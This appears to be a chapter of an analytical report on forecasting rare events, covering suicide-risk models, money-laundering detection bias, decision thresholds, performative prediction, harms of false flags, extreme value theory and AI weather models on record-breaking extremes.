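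Staff evidently acted on many of the alarms, and there is some evidence that patients benefited. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people before and after the programme began. They found fewer non-fatal suicide attempts but no link between the programme and suicide deaths, as Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) recall in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*. The analysis of deaths covered only six months. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in care may have contributed to the fall in attempts. Because it evaluated the model and the outreach together, it also does not show whether the same outreach would have helped as much if clinicians had chosen the patients themselves.

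### Money laundering and the cases nobody investigates

Money laundering often stays hidden, unlike deaths by suicide, which come to light whether or not a model flagged the patient. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a guide from the Dutch banking association NVB, describes how banks rely on automated systems to raise alerts about suspicious transactions, after which staff judge whether each customer's behaviour has a plausible explanation. Traditional systems use fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain amount. *Machine learning methods in Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis by Malkovski (2025), names fewer false alerts as one of the main hopes for machine learning.

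There are few independent figures on how many alerts lead to one confirmed case, for either fixed rules or machine learning, and software vendors benefit from publishing favorable ones. "Confirmed" can also mean that a bank employee found the customer suspicious, that the bank reported the customer to the authorities, or that a court convicted someone. Two banks with identical systems could report very different precision if they used different definitions.

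A larger problem is that banks mostly investigate the customers their systems flag. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 1,000 of whom launder money, and its fixed rules flag 10,000 customers.

| | Launderers | Honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 989,200 | 990,000 |

The bank knows of 200 launderers, and its rules flagged all of them, so the sensitivity calculated from its records is 100%, although the true figure is 20%. A new classifier might also flag 10,000 customers but catch 500 launderers, of whom the bank already knows 150. Its true precision would be 5%, compared with 2% for the old rules. But a test on the bank's records would count the other 350 launderers as false alarms, so the classifier's measured precision would be 1.5% and it would appear worse than the rules.

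Training has the same problem, because the 800 undetected launderers are labelled as honest customers in the data. A classifier may then mostly learn to imitate the old rules. If the bank uses the classifier only to sort the alerts those rules raise, it can save staff a lot of work by discarding false alarms but cannot find any of the 800. A bank that reports a large fall in alerts per confirmed case may therefore be catching no more launderers than before.

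The bank could estimate what it misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged customers. In this example, a sample of 5,000 would contain about four launderers. From four cases, the bank could conclude only that it was missing between about 200 and 2,000 in total. Such checks are expensive when events are rare, but even a rough estimate is more informative than a sensitivity of 100% that follows automatically from how the bank collects its data.

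Payment fraud is easier to measure because cardholders often report charges they don't recognize, which eventually reveals many of the frauds that were missed. But when a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless someone contacts the customer. Accounting fraud is closer to money laundering in this respect, since companies that the regulator never pursued are counted as honest in the data.

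Mittermaier and colleagues note that records of conflict deaths rely heavily on news reports, and that it is often hard to know what share of the violence goes unreported. The Early Warning Project faced this problem when it asked forecasters whether a new mass killing would begin in any of 17 high-risk countries between October 2017 and September 2018. Samuels explains in *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* that the sources used to settle the answers varied by country, depending on what was available. An analyst is more likely to find a mass killing in a country already on such a list than in one that nobody is watching.

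### When a warning changes the outcome

Successful prevention makes a forecast look less accurate. If a clinician's call prevents a flagged veteran from dying by suicide that month, the flag counts as a false alarm. This could explain only a little of REACH VET's low precision, however. Even if outreach had prevented half of the suicides among flagged patients, the model's precision without outreach would have been about 0.1%. Nobody can make a similar estimate for wars and mass killings, because there are too few cases and each country's circumstances are different.

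A randomised trial could measure the effect of the extra outreach on suicide by withholding it from half of the flagged patients, if an ethics board allowed it. But with three or four deaths a month among 6,800 flagged people, a trial that counted only deaths in the month after a flag would need about ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction. Following each patient for more than a month, or also counting non-fatal attempts, which are much more common, would shorten the trial.

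## Limits on using the forecasts for policy and business decisions

Only about one in 2,000 of the veterans that REACH VET flags dies by suicide in the following month. Whether the outreach is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how many of those deaths it prevents, and measures of forecasting accuracy don't include either.

### When a forecast justifies action

Acting on a forecast pays when

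probability of the event × share of the loss averted × loss > cost of acting

Rearranging this gives the probability above which to act:

threshold = cost of acting / (share of the loss averted × loss)

Suppose a breakdown costs a factory 500,000, and servicing a machine costs 10,000 and averts 60% of that loss on average, or 300,000. Servicing is then worth its cost if the probability of a breakdown is above 10,000 / 300,000, or 3.3%. At that threshold, the factory breaks even although 29 out of 30 machines would have kept running without the service. A threshold of 50% would be right only if servicing cost half as much as the loss it averted.

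The rule applies to each case separately, so a high average risk among the flagged cases is not enough. Suppose the factory flags 1,000 machines, of which 200 have a 15% risk of breaking down and 800 have a 1% risk. The average risk is 3.8%, above the threshold.

| Machines serviced | Cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 riskiest | 2.0 million | 9.0 million | 7.0 million |
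| The other 800 | 8.0 million | 2.4 million | −5.6 million |
| All 1,000 | 10.0 million | 11.4 million | 1.4 million |

Servicing every flagged machine makes money, but stopping after the first 200 makes five times as much.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, show how an average can mislead in medicine. A hip or knee replacement costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Only 4.2% died between one and 12 months later, which suggests that few operations were futile. They then fitted a lasso logit with 3,305 variables to two-thirds of the patients and ranked the rest by predicted risk. Among the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died, according to the paper's table. The text gives 56%,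 but only 43.5% fits its statement that this group accounted for 10% of futile operations.

The last case matters because a hospital that relied on the average death rate for the riskiest fifth of patients would greatly overstate the risk of the last ones it turned away. In the same table, that average was 15.2%, but the rate was 24.2% in the riskiest tenth and therefore only about 6% in the second tenth.

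The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If the true base rate is 1% and the factory uses uncorrected probabilities from a model trained on balanced data, it would service every machine with a true risk above 0.035%, which could be almost all of them.

For wars and banking crises, the share of the loss that intervention would avert is often harder to estimate than the probability of the event. In the factory example, the probability threshold for servicing is 2.5% if servicing averts 80% of the loss and 10% if it averts 20%, and a better classifier would not narrow that range.

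### A fixed number of inspections

Many organisations have a fixed number of inspectors and only need to decide where to send them. If every case costs the same to check and has the same amount at stake, only the ranking of cases by predicted risk matters, as for the bank that can investigate 500 transactions a day.

Ranking cases by probability alone is a mistake when the amounts at stake differ. A payment of 50,000 with a 2% chance of fraud has an expected loss of 1,000, which is 20 times that of a payment of 500 with a 10% chance. Distorted probabilities then matter, because the bank has to multiply them by the amounts. They also matter for deciding how many inspectors to hire, since the bank should increase the budget until the last inspection saves only as much as it costs.

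A forecast with low precision can still be worth using if checking each flagged case is cheap. About one in 30 of the patents that Hain and Jurowetzki's autoencoder flagged was a breakthrough. If an engineer can skim a patent for $100, a company pays about $3,000 for each breakthrough it finds, which may be a bargain. REACH VET's precision is far lower, but suppose that contacting each flagged veteran costs $200 and that doing so prevents one in ten of the deaths that would otherwise occur in this group. Each death prevented would then cost $4 million, less than US agencies usually accept for safety rules. But the one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the evaluation of REACH VET found no link between the programme and suicide deaths.

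### Who is at risk and who can be helped

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision with an example about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. If the payoff depends on the action and on the outcome, then

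effect of acting on the payoff = direct effect, given the outcome + effect through changing the outcome

A decision can depend on a prediction, a causal estimate or both. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a prediction of rain, while deciding whether to perform a rain dance requires only an estimate of whether the dance causes rain. In the cost rule, the probability is a prediction, but the share of the loss averted is a causal effect when the purpose of acting is to prevent the event. Deciding whether to send mediators to a country at risk of civil war is therefore closer to the rain dance decision, because even a perfect forecast of war would not show whether mediation works.

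Joint replacement is mostly an umbrella problem, since a patient who will soon die gains little from the operation. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the riskiest patients might have needed it more, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. But in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017), the economist Susan Athey points out that such a model does not solve the harder problem of finding the patients who would benefit most. She also cites a firm that wanted to stop customers from leaving. Only half of the customers at high risk of leaving were among those the firm's efforts helped most.

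Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured the loss from confusing the two groups. In 2017, a university in New York randomly chose half of about 25,000 students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. Because the choice was random, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to any other group.

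| Who gets reminders | Students who apply by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to apply | About 38.5% |
| The half with the largest estimated effect | 41.2% |
| Everyone | About 43% |

Choosing the students most at risk of missing the deadline achieved less than a third of the possible gain, while choosing a random half of the students would have achieved about 50%. Students who were unlikely to apply were apparently also hard to persuade.

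The best method combined machine learning with econometrics. A random forest estimated each student's chance of applying without a reminder, and a logit estimated the reminder's effect, assuming it changed everyone's odds by the same proportion. Using this method to choose which half of the students to remind achieved about 75% of the possible gain, compared with 68% for a method that let the effect vary freely. The simpler model had an advantage because estimates of effects are noisy, much as a logit has an advantage when events are few.

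Applying for aid is not a rare event, which limits how far the result applies to rare events. If an action changes everyone's odds by the same proportion, it changes the probability most for people who start near 50%. With rare events, almost everyone is well below 50%, so the probability changes most for the riskiest cases. For example, halving the odds of war reduces its probability most for the pairs of countries most likely to fight. Ranking by risk is therefore a reasonable starting point for rare events, but it fails if the riskiest cases, such as banks that are already insolvent, can no longer be helped.

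Out-of-sample tests cannot show whether an action works, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same student or bank without it. To estimate the effect, econometricians run randomised trials where they can. Elsewhere they look for natural experiments, such as a rule that applied to some banks but not to similar ones, and they have to defend assumptions that held-out data cannot check.

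### Forecasts that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Warnings that people heed have the opposite effect, making the predicted outcome less likely.

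The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that any widely read economic forecast must be wrong because people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, recounts the reply of three other scholars, who argued that a forecast can match the outcome it causes as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

Suppose a country has a 10% risk of civil war if nobody acts, and other governments send more mediators when the forecast is more alarming, so that

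true risk = 10% × (1 − 5 × forecast)

Suppose a forecast of 10% prompts governments to mediate, which lowers the risk to 5%. If the forecaster then predicts 5%, governments mediate less and the risk rises to 7.5%. Predicting 7.5% gives a risk of 6.25%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 6.7%, which is also the true risk once governments have responded. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if its measure of error is well behaved and outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on a stable model.

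In many real cases, the response to a warning does not increase smoothly with the forecast risk. Suppose governments do nothing when the forecast is 5% or lower, but send a mission when it is higher, which cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. A forecast of 10% would lead to a risk of 1%, while a forecast of 1% would leave the risk at 10%. No forecast would match the risk that follows it, and repeatedly retraining the model on the outcomes would make its forecasts alternate between 1% and 10% indefinitely.

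*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is nevertheless always possible in a statistical sense, but adds that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the mediation example, a forecaster could issue forecasts just above 5% in five cases out of nine and just below 5% in the other four. On average, 5% of the countries would have a war, as predicted, but four in nine would go without an effective mission. Predicting 10% for every country would be inaccurate but would prevent many more wars.

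Acting on forecasts also biases the data used to train the next model. Suppose a group of patients has a 2% risk of suicide, outreach cuts it to 0.5%, and the clinic contacts everyone with a predicted risk above 1%. A model retrained on the new records estimates the group's risk at 0.5%, so the clinic stops contacting these patients and their risk returns to 2%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, warns that acting on predictions can degrade a model's performance. The clinic can reduce the problem by recording whom it contacted and predicting what each patient's risk would be without outreach. But if it contacts every high-risk patient, it has no recent data on what happens to such patients without outreach.

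### People who are wrongly flagged

The cost rule so far counts only what the decision-maker pays. If acting also harms people who would never have had the event, that harm belongs in the calculation:

probability × share averted × loss > cost of acting + (1 − probability) × harm to a person wrongly flagged

If the harm is 20,000 and the other figures are the same as for the factory, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 9.4%. An organisation that does not bear the harm itself has little reason to include it in the calculation.

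Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object more fundamentally to making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They found 47 systems that do this, examined eight closely, and identified seven flaws that engineers cannot easily fix. One is that people often have no way to contest a decision. They cite an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud, which led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, some families were left with huge debts, and the government eventually resigned. Proper appeals would have required staff to review cases individually, which would have removed much of the saving that makes automation attractive.

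Two of their other examples concern errors that arise when a model is used in a new setting. Some US courts predicted violent reoffending with a tool whose training data had a base rate more than ten times the local one, so its risk thresholds led judges to detain too many people. A hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside study, although its vendor had claimed 0.76 to 0.83.

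Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default unless their developers can show how they avoid the seven flaws. The main counterargument is that these decisions involve prediction whether or not anyone uses a model. A judge deciding on bail, for example, has to guess whether the defendant will commit another crime. Kleinberg and colleagues cite their own research as evidence that machine learning can predict this much better than judges do and substantially reduce crime. On this view, a flawed model should be compared with the flawed human judgement it would replace.

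This defence is weakest for very rare events. A judge has to decide about every defendant, but nobody has to accuse a welfare recipient of fraud, and the alternative is often to leave the person alone. In the joint replacement example, the death rates also don't show how many survivors would have their surgery delayed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that refusing the operation to the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would make about 38,500 people wait who would have lived.

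Organisations can limit the harm by treating a flag as a reason to look more closely. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 cases, the classifier flagged 99 events and 9,999 non-events. Suppose an investigator then reviews each file, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the others. The confirmed cases would include 89 real ones and 100 false ones. More than half of the accused would be innocent even after two good checks, and the share would be higher if the investigator trusted the model and repeated its mistakes.

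Wang and colleagues' objections concern decisions about individuals, so they do not apply directly to forecasts of wars or banking crises. Still, a public warning about a country can frighten away investors, which also harms people who had no say in the forecast.

### Events beyond the record

The discussion so far assumes that the training data include cases broadly like the one being predicted. Decision-makers also worry about floods, losses or wars larger than any on record, which tree-based methods are poorly suited to predict. A regression tree predicts the average of the training cases in a leaf, which cannot exceed the largest of them. If the highest flood in the data was five metres, neither a regression tree nor a random forest, which averages trees, can predict six. Boosted trees can slightly exceed the record because they add up corrections, but as with other tree methods, their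 predictions stop changing as a variable rises past its highest value in the data. A linear regression can predict beyond the record by extending its line, but the relationship may not hold there.

Extreme value theory offers a more principled way to extend the data. Statisticians choose a high threshold u and study only the observations above it. For a wide range of distributions, the chance of exceeding a still higher level x is approximately

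P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) × [1 + γ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses over u, and γ sets how heavy the tail is. If γ is 0, the bracketed term becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ) and very large values are extremely unlikely. The tail is heavier if γ is positive, and x has an upper limit if γ is negative.

Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 losses, the largest of which was 6 million. Fifty of the losses exceeded 1 million, by an average of 1 million. The insurer wants to know the probability that the next loss will exceed 10 million. The table shows this probability for three values of γ, with σ chosen in each case so that the average excess is 1 million.

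| γ | σ, in millions | Chance that a loss exceeds 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 in 162,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 in 5,120 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 in 2,000 |

A random forest trained on the same records would put the chance at zero. But the formula's answer depends heavily on γ, which the insurer has to estimate from only 50 losses. If the estimate is 0.25, its standard error is about 0.18, so 0 and 0.5 are both plausible.

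The peaks-over-threshold method assumes that the tail of the loss distribution has a regular shape above the threshold and that future losses will come from the same distribution as past ones. Its simplest form also assumes that losses are independent. Lowering the threshold provides more data but makes the approximation less accurate. Climate change or a new kind of financial product can make past losses a poor guide to future ones, however carefully an insurer chooses the threshold.

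*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes how researchers now combine the formula with machine learning. A random forest, boosted trees or a neural network estimates σ and γ from the characteristics of each case. The theoretical formula then extends the prediction beyond the data, so the flexible methods are used only where data are plentiful. This approach works for outcomes that have a size, such as losses, deaths or water levels. It is much less useful for predicting whether a war will begin, unless the forecaster can treat the outbreak as a measurable tension passing a critical level.

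### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Weather forecasting has provided the clearest test of whether machine learning can predict events stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when a cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active in the tropics. For another, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested both versions on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

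The model version trained on strong cyclones predicted these storms fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without them predicted that storms would weaken when they were about to become catastrophic. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were as accurate as the first version's, so a user who checked only the average score would have missed the problem.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but they did not help, probably because different physical processes drive those storms. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network still predicted that storms in that region would intensify. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained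 on all the data. The network could apply what it had learned in one region to another with similar physics, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

Newer models do much better on extremes. FourCastNet gave a single forecast from each starting point, while recent models produce many. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF. FGN, one of these models, gave better probabilities than ECMWF's system for a cyclone's location in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too low.

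The results for heat are stronger. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined temperatures that broke local records in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39% and 45% of these records were hotter than all of the physics-based system's possible futures. For WeatherNext 2, an operational version of FGN, the share was 9% to 17%. A standard regression-based correction reduced the physics-based system's share to 9% to 16%, so traditional statistics removed most of this gap. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, its Brier score for records was 24% better than the uncorrected system's, compared with 14% for the corrected one.

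Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that newer models predicted record heat and cold better at almost every range from two to ten days ahead. For wind, the advantage shrank as the margin over the old record grew. The team warns that the models' rankings can reverse when researchers check the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the actual weather.

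Some earlier studies favoured physics-based models for record-breaking weather, but Wessel and colleagues attribute this largely to unfair comparisons. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of all possible futures, which is rarely extreme, while a single physics-based run is one possible future and sometimes overshoots. Testing both only on days when a record was broken therefore favours the physics-based model, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that the models contained similar amounts of information and that their ranking depends strongly on how a score weighs misses against false alarms.

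None of this contradicts the result of Sun and colleagues, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. A record temperature for London is ordinary in many other places, so predicting it may only require a model to apply what it learned from other regions, as FourCastNet did between oceans. Wars and financial crises have fewer parallels elsewhere, and no known equations describe them. A model might learn about a country's first banking crisis from crises in other countries, but a kind of crisis that has never happened anywhere is more like the cyclones that Sun and colleagues withheld from training.

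### Whether to rely on very small probabilities

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, is the best-known critic of relying on estimated probabilities for extreme events. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he argues that past data are least useful for estimating the probability of the events with the largest consequences. A small error in the assumed shape of the distribution's tail leads to a huge error in the estimated risk. He recommends focusing more on consequences, which are easier to know, and preparing to survive a disaster whatever its probability. A bank that follows this advice would hold more capital instead of trying to predict the next crisis.

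The insurer's table supports the first part of his argument, because three tails that fit the average excess equally well give probabilities that differ by up to a factor of 81. If γ is 1 or more, the formula implies an infinite average loss, and the cost rule no longer works.

Ranking risks is less demanding. Suppose a second insurer has just as many losses above 1 million, but they exceed that amount by only half a million on average. If both insurers have the same γ, the first is more likely to have a loss above 10 million at every value in the table, so a regulator with time to inspect only one has reason to inspect the first. The ranking can still be wrong if the tails have different shapes. With a γ of 0 for the first insurer and 0.5 for the second, the second is about 22 times as likely to have a loss above 10 million.

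Even a very uncertain probability can be enough for a decision, because the cost rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above the threshold. A precaution with a threshold of one in a million is worth taking under all three tails in the table, and one with a threshold of one in 1,000 is not worth taking under any of them. At a threshold of one in 10,000, the decision depends on which tail is used, and 50 large losses are too few to choose between them.
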